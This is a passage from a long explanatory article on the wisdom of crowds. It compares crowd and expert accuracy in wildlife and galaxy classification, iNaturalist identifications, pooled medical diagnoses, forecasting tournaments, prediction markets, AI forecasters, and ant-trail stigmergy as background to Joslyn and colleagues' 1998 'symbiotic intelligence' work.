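Here *p* is each species' share of the votes and *S* is the number of species named, ignoring "nothing here". A unanimous vote scores 0 and an even split scores 1, so the giraffe scores 0, the hyena about 0.65 and the impala about 0.95. The crowd was right on 99.8 per cent of the expert-checked pictures that scored below 0.5, but on only 71 per cent of those above 0.75. An expert can therefore find most of the errors by reviewing only the high-scoring pictures, which are a minority of the total.

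### More volunteers help, except with rare animals

The crowd agreed with the experts on 97.9 per cent of 3,829 randomly chosen pictures. Swanson and colleagues estimated that a single volunteer was about 85 per cent accurate, five together 90 per cent and ten 95 per cent, with little improvement after twenty. If five people who were each right 85 per cent of the time erred independently, they would reach about 97 per cent together, even with only two options to choose from, so the volunteers' mistakes must cluster on the same difficult pictures.

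Individual experts matched the final expert verdict on 96.6 per cent of pictures, slightly less often than the crowd did. Experts who look through thousands of photographs get tired and sometimes click the wrong animal. But the crowd's narrow lead applies only to pictures in which the median volunteer reported a single species. In the 2015 sample, which included pictures of mixed herds, Swanson and colleagues found that the crowd was right 96.6 per cent of the time. In 42 of its 142 failures, the crowd had correctly named one of two species present but missed the other.

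The average also conceals large differences between species. These figures come from the 2015 sample.

| Species | Pictures containing it | Crowd correct |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 888 | 99.7% |
| Wildebeest | 1,740 | 99.3% |
| Giraffe | 92 | 100% |
| Thomson's gazelle | 199 | 99.0% |
| Impala | 181 | 95.0% |
| Grant's gazelle | 67 | 82.1% |
| Topi | 20 | 75.0% |
| Jackal | 3 | 33.3% |

The volunteers mistook Grant's gazelle for Thomson's gazelle eleven times. The two look alike, and the cameras photographed Thomson's gazelle about five times as often. The jackal figure is based on only three pictures. But in the 2016 study, which added extra pictures of rare species, the crowd was still right only 70 per cent of the time when it reported a jackal. Volunteers have no difficulty with some rare animals, such as the porcupine.

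Extra votes barely improved accuracy for civets, genets and striped hyenas, and it remained low even with 30 volunteers. Swanson and colleagues suggest that people get little practice with rare animals and are especially eager to report them. Even a low error rate can also make many reports of a rare species false. The crowd reported genets in only 27 of roughly 323,000 bursts containing animals. If it had mistaken another animal for a genet just once in every 20,000 bursts, about 16 of those 27 reports would be false. A conservationist who studies genets should therefore check every reported sighting, even though the crowd is almost always right across all the park's animals.

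The 98 per cent figure does not necessarily hold elsewhere. *Camera settings and biome influence the accuracy of citizen science approaches* compared Snapshot Serengeti with two projects that also took the most popular answer. It found that volunteers for AmazonCam Tambopata reached 93.5 per cent, and those for Wildwatch Kenya did worse.

### Galaxy Zoo

The Serengeti project borrowed its method from astronomy. Since 2007, Galaxy Zoo has asked volunteers to classify galaxies by shape in photographs from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey and other telescope projects. *The Eighth Data Release of the Sloan Digital Sky Survey* (2011) reports that about 100,000 people supplied more than 40 million classifications in the first phase. Many images have received as many as 80 classifications each, according to *Ideas for Citizen Science in Astronomy* (2014), and a later round described in *Galaxy Zoo*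 (2018) used at least 40. Volunteers first answer broad questions about a galaxy's shape, then move on to finer details.

*Galaxy Zoo* (Lintott and colleagues, 2008) compared the volunteers' results with three data sets compiled by professional astronomers and found more than 90 per cent agreement in most cases. *Galaxy Zoo 2* (Willett and colleagues, 2013) gives results by feature. Volunteers agreed with one expert catalogue on 94.9 per cent of galaxies with a central bar and 91.6 per cent of those with a ring. They agreed with another expert catalogue on between 83 and 84 per cent of galaxies with a ring. These comparisons include only galaxies on which the volunteers had reached a strong consensus, so they probably overstate accuracy for the doubtful ones.

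Agreement was much lower in Radio Galaxy Zoo, where volunteers have the harder task of matching patches of radio emission to the galaxies that produce them. *Radio Galaxy Zoo* (2015) found that the volunteers' most popular answer matched that of ten experts on 74 of 100 test images. Most of the disagreements involved complicated images or ones on which the experts agreed with each other more than the volunteers did.

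Image resolution also limits what volunteers can judge. *The Galaxy Zoo Catalogs for the Galaxy And Mass Assembly (GAMA) Survey* (2024) warns against using volunteers' answers about details smaller than a kiloparsec (about 3,300 light years) in distant galaxies. The images do not resolve such details, so asking more volunteers would not help.

### How the question shapes the answer

Snapshot Serengeti has no "I don't know" button because students in a trial pressed it too often, which gave the researchers no information about the animal. Some unsure volunteers evidently pressed "nothing here" instead. Swanson and colleagues found that the share of "nothing here" votes on a picture that did contain an animal was the best indicator of whether experts could identify the animal.

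Removing the button also had a drawback. The experts judged 29 of the 3,829 pictures impossible to identify, but the site still produced an answer for each. Those answers made up more than a third of the crowd's recorded errors. Someone who downloads the data without checking the level of disagreement would see a definite species where the correct answer was "unidentifiable".

Lukyanenko, Parsons and Wiersma (2014), in *The IQ of the Crowd*, address the wider problem of information quality in "structured user-generated content", meaning data that people enter into fields or categories designed by someone else. The Serengeti counts show how much the design matters. In the 2015 figures, the volunteers' median count was right for 97.5 per cent of lone animals but only 18.5 per cent of groups of ten. Some of the disagreement probably arose because the question was ambiguous. When animals stood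 both near the camera and far away, the counts tended to form two clusters, presumably because some people counted only the nearer animals. An instruction to count every visible animal might resolve that ambiguity, which taking the median cannot do. Swanson and colleagues recommend reporting the range that contains the middle half of the counts.

### iNaturalist: voting after seeing earlier answers

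On iNaturalist, people upload a photograph or sound recording of an organism, and users propose identifications that later users can see. Image-recognition software also suggests names. An observation can become "Research Grade" when it has at least two identifications and more than two-thirds of them agree on a species. Anyone may vote, and experts' votes carry no extra weight, according to Callaghan, Campbell and colleagues, in *Guidelines and best practices for the scientific use of global iNaturalist data*.

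With so few votes required, it matters a great deal whether the second person judges independently. If two people are each right 80 per cent of the time and err independently, they will be right on at least 94 per cent of the observations they agree on. If the second person endorses whatever the first one chose, the figure remains 80 per cent.

Some endorsements are of this kind. *iNaturalist as a tool in the study of tropical molluscs* describes users confirming mistaken suggestions from the software, which typically proposes European or North American species even for animals photographed in Brazil. In the forum thread *Identification Quality On iNaturalist*, a user from southern Africa describes a local culture of agreeing with "our" experts because of their reputation.

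iNaturalist has nevertheless reported high accuracy in a series of tests that began in January 2024. Its staff draw a random sample of observations and ask users with a suitable record to identify them again. The first test put Research Grade observations at 95 per cent correct, as its title, *We estimate the accuracy of Research Grade observations to be 95% correct*, announces. In the second, iNaturalist (2024) estimated 97 per cent for Research Grade and 79 per cent for observations that still needed identification. The difference between the grades does not measure the benefit of voting, because easy species are more likely to reach Research Grade in the first place.

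The third test used 10,000 observations instead of 1,000, and iNaturalist (2024) again found 95 per cent of the Research Grade ones correct. Among common European fungi the figure was only 81 per cent, with a margin of error from 68 to 91 per cent. In a fourth test, the overall Research Grade figure was again 95 per cent. iNaturalist's *Observation Accuracy Experiment v0.4 is Underway* (2024) notes that even after 12,464 Research Grade observations, the samples of rare species were too small for confident estimates.

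A more recent test, which Callaghan and colleagues attribute to iNaturalist in 2025, found 1 per cent of Research Grade observations wrong and 8 per cent uncertain, so accuracy could be anywhere from 91 to 99 per cent. Users who examined another 10,000-observation test in early 2026 reported the familiar weakness with rarely observed species. One of them notes in the forum thread *Accuracy Experiment* that species with 100 or fewer observations were the least likely to be identified correctly, while those with more than 100,000 were the most likely.

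The tests treat the checkers' answers as correct, even though the checkers can see the existing identification. iNaturalist acknowledges users' concern that some checkers may endorse a species they could not have identified themselves. In *obs jakob and wouter have ID'd* (2017), Loarie announced plans for specialists to make "blind" identifications, which would be a stricter test.

Even experts working blind would be unable to identify the species in some photographs. *A Method for Conveying Confidence in iNaturalist Observations* examined 957 observations of marine species living outside their native range or of uncertain origin. The researchers could not score 37 per cent of them, because the photographs were poor or only a molecular test could distinguish the species.

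### Pooling physicians' diagnoses

Diagnoses are harder to combine by vote than choices from a list of 48 animals, because physicians can name almost any disease and usually have several in mind. The Human Diagnosis Project, or Human Dx, is an online platform where physicians and medical students write up cases for others to solve. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) used 1,572 of these cases and answers from 2,069 people. About a fifth of these people were fully qualified attending physicians, a fifth were students, and most of the rest were physicians still in training.

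Each person had ranked the possible diagnoses independently. Barnett and colleagues gave a person's first choice one point, the second half a point and the third a third of a point, then added up the points. Suppose one physician lists pneumonia and then pulmonary embolism, another lists them in the opposite order, and a third lists a heart attack and then pulmonary embolism. Pulmonary embolism becomes the group's leading diagnosis with 2 points because all three physicians listed it, although only one put it first. Pneumonia scores 1.5 and heart attack 1.

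Barnett and colleagues counted a list as correct if the case author's diagnosis appeared among its top three. Individuals were correct on 62.5 per cent of cases, pairs on about 75 per cent, groups of five on about 80 per cent and groups of nine on 85.6 per cent. Part of this gain might come from groups producing fuller lists, since a physician who names only one disease has one chance to be right. But when the researchers took one diagnosis from each person and one from the group, groups of nine still beat individuals by almost 20 percentage points.

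The groups also did better than specialists working alone. On 166 cases in their own fields, 54 specialists were right 66.3 per cent of the time. Pairs of physicians from other fields reached 77.7 per cent, and groups of nine reached 85.5 per cent. But the specialists were a weak benchmark, because individual non-specialists scored 63.9 per cent on the same cases. Also, the cases were written summaries in which someone had already selected the relevant facts. On a ward, much of the difficulty is deciding what to ask and which tests to order. Barnett and colleagues call for studies in clinical settings.

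Ralf Kurvers of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development and co-workers have tested pooling judgements in several branches of medicine. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) combined radiologists' separate decisions about whether to recall a patient after breast screening, using a majority vote, a quorum of votes for recall, and a weighted quorum. All three methods caught more cancers than single radiologists, with fewer false alarms, and the collective outperformed even the best radiologist.

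*Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* found that pooled readings of spinal X-rays beat the best reader only when the readers were similarly skilled. If one of three independent readers is right 90 per cent of the time and the other two only 60 per cent, the majority is right about 79 per cent of the time, so the patient would do better with the best reader alone. Pooling is therefore most useful when nobody knows who the best reader is.

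Pooling free-text diagnoses also requires deciding which answers mean the same thing. Kurvers and colleagues (2023), in *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics*, used software to match each diagnosis to a standard medical concept before adding up the points. They applied this method to 1,333 cases and groups of up to ten people. Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, extended pooling to simulated groups of general practitioners, with and without decision-support software.

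AI is now a harder standard for human crowds to meet. Berger and colleagues tested a procedure in which one person and an AI system judge a case separately and a second person settles any disagreement. On 100 magnified images of skin lesions, this procedure was 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority of three people, and it was also more accurate than majorities of fifteen. But the AI system alone was more accurate than the procedure, both on these images and in all five of the other data sets, which covered further skin images, deepfakes, forecasting and criminal rearrest.

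That result would be surprising if people and machines erred independently. The procedure would then be right 88 per cent of the time with people who are right 75 per cent of the time and a machine that is right 85 per cent. In practice, people and machines often failed on the same cases, and people's errors resembled each other's even more closely in five of the six data sets. The human votes therefore reduced accuracy compared with the machine alone. Berger and colleagues' main defence of the procedure is that a person approves every decision.

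### When the experts are wrong

Mistakes by the experts who supply the reference answers can bias these accuracy figures in either direction. If experts mislabel 3 per cent of pictures, a perfect crowd would appear 97 per cent accurate, while a crowd that made exactly the same mistakes would appear perfect.

Galaxy Zoo provides a clear case of the first kind. Lintott and colleagues compared the volunteers' classifications with an astronomer's catalogue of the direction in which spiral galaxies wind. The two disagreed on ten of roughly 2,500 galaxies, and re-examination showed that all ten were errors in the catalogue.

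Shared mistakes are harder to detect. At Snapshot Serengeti, two of the researchers reviewed a picture only when an expert disagreed with the crowd or found the picture difficult. If the expert and the crowd confidently made the same mistake, nobody reviewed it, and it counted as a correct answer. The risk of missing shared mistakes is greater on iNaturalist, where checkers see the answer they are checking.

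Experts sometimes disagree on the reference answer. When more than one expert counted the animals in the same Serengeti picture, they agreed only 74 per cent of the time. The volunteers' median matched the expert count in 75 per cent of pictures, and Swanson and colleagues could hardly have expected a closer match. On Human Dx, the reference answer is whatever the case author intended, and someone must judge whether "hyperparathyroidism" and "parathyroid adenoma" are the same diagnosis. In the study by Barnett and colleagues, two of the researchers agreed well but not perfectly on such judgements, and one of them then scored all the answers.

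These problems weaken claims that a crowd is 98 per cent accurate or slightly better than an expert. They matter much less for the finding that nine physicians outperform one, because the researchers scored both against the same reference answers. Random errors in those answers would tend to shrink the measured gap. Only errors that matched popular misconceptions could exaggerate it.

*Quantifying error in occurrence data* looked for mistakes in the professionals' records as well as the crowd's. It compared Research Grade observations on iNaturalist with digitised herbarium specimens for ten plant families in the southeastern United States. Misidentification was relatively uncommon in both, and occurred at comparable rates.

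## Combining forecasts: weighted polls and prediction markets

Forecasters judge events that have not happened yet, unlike volunteers who identify the animals in Serengeti photographs. Forecasting communities therefore ask for probabilities and score them over many questions. The scores also provide a record of who has been right, which most online communities lack.

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score. It is the sum of the squared differences between each possible outcome's forecast probability and its actual value, which is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a forecaster who thinks an event 90 per cent likely. If it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)², or 0.02. If it doesn't, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)²,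 or 1.62. Scores range from 0, the best, to 2, the worst. Answering 50 per cent on a yes-or-no question always scores 0.5. Many researchers count only one of the two squares, which halves every score.

Forecasters do best under this rule by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70 per cent likely and says so can expect a score of 0.42. Reporting 100 per cent instead raises the expected score to 0.60, and reporting 50 per cent raises it to 0.50. In general, a person who believes *p* and reports *q* can expect 2*p*(1 − *p*) + 2(*q* − *p*)², and the second term is zero only when *q* = *p*. The incentive to report honestly is weaker in a contest that rewards only the top few places, because exaggeration improves the chance of a very good score as well as a very bad one.

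### Weighting and extremising

The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock of the University of Pennsylvania, collected probabilities on a website and combined them statistically. Its best methods differed from a plain average in three ways.

The algorithm gave more weight to recent forecasts because questions stayed open for 102 days on average and an old forecast might predate important news. The weight declined gradually with age because using only the current day's forecasts would have left too few people. The algorithm also gave more weight to forecasters with good records, a milder version of relying on a small crowd of proven judges. Finally, it pushed the average away from 50 per cent, which is called extremising.

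A weighted poll might, for example, count a month-old forecast half as much as a fresh one and a proven forecaster's forecast double (these weights are invented).

| Forecaster | Probability | Odds | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proven, forecast yesterday | 80% | 4 to 1 | 2 |
| Unproven, forecast yesterday | 70% | 2.33 to 1 | 1 |
| Proven, forecast a month ago | 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 1 |

The plain average is 70 per cent. Extremising usually works on the logarithms of the odds, which here are 1.39, 0.85 and 0.41. Their weighted average is 1.01, which converts back to odds of 2.73 to 1, or 73 per cent. Multiplying 1.01 by an extremising factor of 2 gives odds of about 7.5 to 1, or 88 per cent.

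The combined forecast can reasonably be higher than anyone's own if the forecasters hold different pieces of evidence. For example, two people might start out thinking an event is as likely as not, then each learn one fact that raises the odds to 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. If the facts are unrelated, someone who knew both would multiply the odds and get 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. The average of the two forecasts is still 67 per cent, because each person has left out what the other knows. Applying an extremising factor of 2 to that average gives exactly 80 per cent. But if both people learned the same fact, 67 per cent is already right, and any extremising makes the forecast worse.

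The best extremising factor depends on how much forecasters' evidence overlaps. Satopää and colleagues (2014) use the success of extremising as evidence about why forecasters disagree. If every forecast were a noisy estimate of the same probability, there would be little reason to go outside the range of the forecasts. Doing so often helps, so forecasters are probably interpreting different information.

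Random error is another reason to make an averaged forecast more extreme. Someone whose considered judgement would be 97 per cent can err upwards by at most 3 points but downwards by many more, so errors tend to pull the average towards 50 per cent. Baron, Ungar and colleagues (2014) point out in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* that the median does not have this problem, and arguably neither does the average of the log-odds.

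Pushing forecasts away from 50 per cent can also be a mistake. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* notes that the push should be away from the prior probability, meaning how likely the event was before anyone saw the evidence. Suppose a kind of event happens 10 per cent of the time, and two people with unrelated evidence each estimate a 20 per cent chance. Together, their evidence justifies a forecast of 36 per cent. Doubling the log-odds as before would instead give 6 per cent, because 20 per cent is below 50.

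Extremising also makes a wrong forecast worse. In the example with three forecasters, moving from 73 to 88 per cent improves the Brier score from 0.14 to 0.03 if the event happens and worsens it from 1.07 to 1.56 if it doesn't. The move improves the average score only if such events happen more than about 81 per cent of the time. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* objects that the factor is an extra number that somebody has to choose. A factor that worked on past questions may be too large for a site where forecasters can see each other's answers, since their evidence will overlap more.

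### The Good Judgment Project's tournament

IARPA, a research agency that serves the American intelligence community, sponsored a forecasting tournament between five university-based groups. The tournament's first two seasons ran between September 2011 and April 2013. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Mellers and colleagues scored 199 questions over the two seasons.

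The Good Judgment Project recruited its forecasters through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs, and required a bachelor's degree and about two hours of psychological and political tests. Of those who qualified, 83 per cent were men and almost two-thirds had some postgraduate training. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) describe 743 of the participants as above average in intelligence and political knowledge. The results therefore apply to an unusually well-informed crowd. Participants who answered enough questions received $150 for the first season and $250 for the second, regardless of accuracy.

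The project randomly assigned people to work alone, in teams or in a prediction market, and gave some of them about 45 minutes of training in probability. The training taught them, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. In the second season, the project put the 60 best performers from the first season (roughly the top 2 per cent) into five teams of "superforecasters". The table shows average Brier scores in the second season for questions that were open for at least a month.

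| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the first week, untrained people working alone were only slightly more accurate than someone who always said 50 per cent. The superforecasters were as accurate in the first week as people working alone were in the final week.

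These are averages of individuals' scores, so they do not measure how good the combined forecasts were. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, report that the project's best algorithms outperformed the plain average of untrained people working alone by 60 per cent, and the other research groups by 40 per cent. They credit recruitment, training and collaboration with improvements of about 10 per cent each, and the extremising algorithm with the largest improvement, a further 35 per cent over unweighted averaging. Of the combined daily forecasts, 86.2 per cent were on the right side of 50 per cent, but this figure is less informative because it treats forecasts of 51 and 99 per cent alike.

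The evidence that training and teamwork improved forecasts is strong because forecasters were randomly assigned to them. The superforecasters' success is harder to explain because they received a flattering title and elite teammates at the same time. If their first-season success had been mostly luck, their scores should have fallen back towards the average in the second season. They did not, although better teammates could have hidden some decline. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how well ordinary forecasters would have done with the same title.

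The best-known evidence about experts comes from a 2005 book in which Tetlock analysed about 29,000 predictions by 284 specialists. He found that they were overconfident and had difficulty beating even simple statistical models. But those experts answered different questions from the Good Judgment Project's forecasters, and did so anonymously and without competing, so their results cannot show how they would have done against the project. The 60 and 40 per cent margins compare the project with its own control group and with rival researchers, not with intelligence analysts. The popular claim that superforecasters beat analysts who could read classified material therefore needs separate evidence, from a test in which both groups answered the same questions.

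### How trades become a price

A prediction market combines people's beliefs through their trades, so nobody has to state them. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event is 70 per cent likely values the contract at 70 cents and expects to profit by buying it at 60.

The Good Judgment Project's markets were continuous double auctions, in which traders post offers to buy or sell and trade whenever two offers match. If 100 contracts are on sale at 60 cents and another 100 at 63, a trader who buys 150 because of good news will move the latest price from 60 to 63 cents. Other traders can see the change even if they never learn the news.

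The price depends on traders' money as well as their beliefs. In one simple model, traders choose their stakes to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, which stops them from risking everything on one bet. At a price *q*, a trader with wealth *w* who believes the probability is *p* will want to hold this many contracts, with a negative number meaning a bet against the event:

*w*(*p* − *q*) / (*q*(1 − *q*))

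Bets for and against an event balance when the price equals the traders' average belief, weighted by wealth. If three traders with $100 each put the event's probability at 50, 60 and 85 per cent, the price will be 65 cents. If the third has $600 instead, the price will be 77.5 cents. Traders who have been right before tend to have more money, so their beliefs have more influence on the price without an algorithm to weight them.

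In this model, however, the price is still an average, and nothing extremises it. If each trader relies only on private evidence, the price will be too close to 50 per cent for the same reason that a poll average is. Real traders can do better by treating the price as evidence of what others know.

### Markets compared with polls

Tetlock told Penn Today that prediction markets should "always win" in theory (*Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*). *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) tested this by randomly assigning more than 2,400 people to markets or to "prediction polls", in which they submitted probabilities and saw their Brier scores. The experiment covered 261 events over two seasons of a geopolitical forecasting tournament.

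In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the polls. But polls of people working in teams were more accurate than the markets once the researchers had weighted each forecast by its age and the forecaster's past performance, then recalibrated the result. The polls' advantage was largest in the early stages of long-running questions.

A community that takes a plain average of forecasts would therefore do better to run a market, but one that keeps records and can adjust its forecasts might prefer a poll. The winning polls also benefited from teamwork, so the experiment does not show that statistical methods alone would make a poll of people working separately better than a market.

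A site can also use both methods. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, had the same people trade on geopolitical events and report their beliefs. Forecasts that combined the reports with the prices were significantly more accurate than prices alone, so the traders evidently had information that their trades did not fully reflect.

### Evidence from today's markets

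Commercial markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi now offer far more data, but much of the analysis comes from interested parties. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, examined 1,141 markets and about a million trades on Hypermind, a smaller platform. When prices were grouped into bands five percentage points wide, they differed from the actual frequency of events by less than one point on average. The report is Hypermind's own, and the result stated in its title favours the company.

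A market can be well calibrated, meaning that its prices match how often events happen, without being very informative. If it rains on 30 per cent of days, someone who forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Brier scores also reward forecasts that distinguish wet days from dry ones, but they depend on how hard the questions are, so a platform that asks easier questions will look more accurate.

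The timing of the forecast also matters. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, collected 208 questions from Manifold, a play-money market. On the halved version of the Brier score, where a constant forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25, closing prices scored an excellent 0.098. Prices for the same questions in September 2024 scored only 0.204, partly because some of the markets had not yet attracted any bets. Closing prices can include news that has nearly settled the question, so they are weak evidence of how useful the market was months earlier.

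Improving on a market price after seeing it is a tougher test. *The copier line* (2026) examined 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark for comparing AI systems with people. Of these, 442 scored worse than the market price they had been shown, and none demonstrably beat it.

Real-money prices can still be biased when a contract has a long time to run. A trader who buys a near-certain $1 contract at 97 cents earns about 3 per cent if it pays out in a year. Unless the platform pays interest, traders who can earn more elsewhere have no reason to push the price higher, so 97 cents may understate their confidence.

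Traders can manipulate a market's price, but doing so can be expensive. In the earlier example, three traders with $100 each produced a price of 65 cents. If a newcomer with $300 trades as though the event were 95 per cent likely, the model's price rises to 80 cents and the newcomer holds about 280 contracts. If the true probability is 65 per cent, the newcomer will lose about $42 on average to the other traders. The chance to profit from that loss attracts people to bet the other way, and the more money they bring, the harder the false price is to maintain. A campaign that wants a favourable headline might still consider $42, or a much larger sum in a busier market, worth paying. False forecasts in an unpaid poll cost nothing, but a poll that weights people by their records can give newcomers very little influence.

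The rules for settling a question are another weak point. The blogger Scott Alexander complains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that prediction markets are constantly "gaming resolution criteria". Douven had to exclude a Manifold question that would resolve in favour of whichever side had the most holders when the market closed. Traders on such a question determine the outcome they are predicting, so an accurate price would give no information about the outside world.

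### A crowd against one forecaster chosen at random

Plain averages are often less accurate than weighted polls and well-used markets. Douven cites analyses by José Fontanari and co-workers of professional forecasts, in which the mean or median was often only modestly better than a randomly selected forecaster. In one of these analyses, the group's errors tended to be larger when forecasters disagreed more.

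Averaging forecasts improves accuracy little when forecasters nearly agree, because it reduces squared error only by the variance of their estimates. If three people forecast 60, 70 and 80 per cent and the event happens, their Brier scores average 0.193, while their mean forecast scores 0.18, an improvement of 7 per cent. Professionals who read the same reports and news are likely to differ by a similarly small amount.

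Fontanari and co-workers also suspect that the wisdom of crowds looks like a law of nature because people pay attention to its striking successes. This is a fair criticism of the usual anecdotes. Galton's ox is famous because the crowd came within 1 per cent of its weight, and few people would retell a story about a crowd that was wrong by a third. The criticism applies less to the IARPA tournament, where forecasters committed themselves before anyone knew the answers and failures counted as much as successes. Reporting the results of the project's best algorithms still involves some selection, but Mellers and colleagues note that the project produced the best forecasts two years in a row.

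A modest improvement can be useful when averaging takes almost no effort and nobody knows which forecaster to trust, but it is not a reason to expect a raw average to be highly accurate. The large gains in the tournament came from adding training, teamwork, track records and extremising.

### AI forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. In September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal cup for the first time on Metaculus, a site where people submit probabilities instead of trading, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). In December, Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) that ten professional forecasters had beaten a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, compared with 20 points a year earlier. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals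 by 12 points, so adding weaker bots made the forecasts worse. Language models' errors are also correlated, which limits the benefit of combining them. Douven asked 15 models, without web access, about 94 questions resolved after their training data ended. Their plain average scored 0.313, worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50 per cent. Weighting the models based on earlier questions improved the score to 0.241. The larger weights tended to go to models whose errors were less correlated with the others', not to the most accurate models. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas had three small models from different companies discuss 44 World Cup outcomes, and the resulting forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from Polymarket's prices. One of the three models did better alone than the group did, though nobody could have known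 beforehand which it would be. When copies of a single model discussed how many discs were in a jar, they did no better than the average of their separate guesses.

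## Knowledge from the traces users leave: the work of Joslyn and colleagues

Unlike forecasters or the volunteers who label photographs, people who click a link or buy a book usually don't intend to give a judgement. Their choices still show what they found relevant, and a website can use a record of those choices to guide the next visitor. Coordination through traces left in a shared environment is called stigmergy. The zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word in 1959 to explain how termites build without a plan. A termite that comes across a lump of earth tends to add another.

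### How ants find the shorter path, and how they miss it

In the late 1980s, Simon Goss, Jean-Louis Deneubourg and co-workers in Brussels connected a nest of Argentine ants to food with a bridge that split into two branches, one twice as long as the other. These ants lay scent as they walk, and at a fork they tend to take the branch that smells more strongly. The first ants chose more or less at random. Those that took the short branch got back sooner, so scent built up faster there and drew more ants. In most trials, nearly all the traffic ended up on the short branch without any ant having compared the two.

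The same positive feedback can keep a colony on a bad route. When the researchers opened the short branch half an hour after the long one, most of the ants continued to use the long one.

A formula that Deneubourg's group fitted to ants' choices between two equal branches shows why. If *A* ants have crossed one branch and *B* ants the other, the next ant takes the first branch with probability

(20 + *A*)² / ((20 + *A*)² + (20 + *B*)²)

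After 60 crossings of one branch and 20 of the other, the next ant has an 80 per cent chance of taking the busier branch, although that branch has had only 75 per cent of the traffic, so the lead tends to grow. If 180 ants have crossed the long branch before a short one opens, only about one ant in a hundred will try the new branch. The formula ignores evaporation, which removes abandoned trails but has little effect on those that ants keep renewing.

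A web page that lists its links in order of past clicks can behave in either way. It may bring a good link to the top without an editor, or keep visitors on a mediocre one that got there first. (Wikis are another case of stigmergy, since one person's edit prompts the next.)

### Joslyn, Principia Cybernetica and Los Alamos

Cliff Joslyn worked on this idea in two overlapping groups. One was the Principia Cybernetica Project, an online collaboration developing a philosophy based on cybernetics, evolution and self-organisation. Joslyn wrote about social evolution for its website in 1995 with Valentin Turchin and Francis Heylighen. The other was the Distributed Knowledge Systems Team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where he worked with Luis Rocha and Johan Bollen. According to Principia Cybernetica's *PCP Research on Intelligent Webs* (1999), the Los Alamos team and Heylighen's group at the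 Free University of Brussels both wanted to "mine" the knowledge implicit in web documents, in the links between them and in how people use them, as a first step towards a "global brain".

Norman Johnson, Steen Rasmussen, Joslyn, Rocha, Steven Smith and Marianna Kantor, listed in that order, wrote the 1998 paper on "symbiotic intelligence" for a conference on artificial life in Los Angeles that June. It cites separate work by Johnson for its maze simulation, and work by Bollen and Heylighen for its experiment with human users, so it is safer to connect Joslyn with the paper's general argument than with either demonstration.

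### The argument of the 1998 paper

Johnson, Rasmussen and colleagues (1998) argue in *Symbiotic Intelligence* that societies have long solved problems that none of their members understood, and they attribute this to self-organisation. Many people act on local information, and their interactions make some arrangements more common than others without a central planner. Better transport, communication and knowledge storage then allowed the largest working groups to grow from tribes to city-states, nations and global coalitions.

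Central planning, on this view, works only while the planner understands a system well enough to predict it. Beyond that point there is only trial and error. Adding more planners does not help much, because committees stop being useful above a certain size. People are good at analysing small amounts of varied information but are overwhelmed by vast amounts of uniform data, while computers have trouble with complex data in any quantity. Johnson and colleagues expected the internet to combine the strengths of both, for three reasons:

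- It integrates processes that used to be separate: storing information, communicating it, computing with it, and having people interpret it.
- It records traces of use. A printed scientific paper shows which earlier papers its authors cited, but finding out who read it was very expensive. An online paper can log its readers at almost no cost.
- It transmits accurately. A phrase whispered around a circle of children soon changes, whereas a web page reaches the thousandth reader intact.

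On the project's website, *The Symbiotic Intelligence Project*, Johnson and Rasmussen (1998) illustrate the second capability with Amazon's lists of related titles. No librarian could keep such lists up to date for two million books. Amazon compiled them from what buyers of one book had also ordered, so the buyers produced a useful catalogue without meaning to.

Johnson and colleagues conclude from these capabilities that people on a network may solve problems that no individual, organisation or government could solve directly. They advise managers and governments to encourage diversity, widen access to information and decentralise control.

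The broadest part of this argument is very hard to test. Johnson and colleagues use "problem solving" to include a system merely settling into a new state after a change, and they admit that this usage can be problematic. Almost any society that survives a shock would qualify, and there is no reference answer to score it against. They also cite the Soviet Union as an overly centralised government that failed, but one collapse with many possible causes is weak evidence for a general law.

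A network that transmits reports accurately also spreads false ones along with the true. The claim about traces is more specific and easier to check: a computer's record of what people choose should contain knowledge that other people can use.

### The maze simulation

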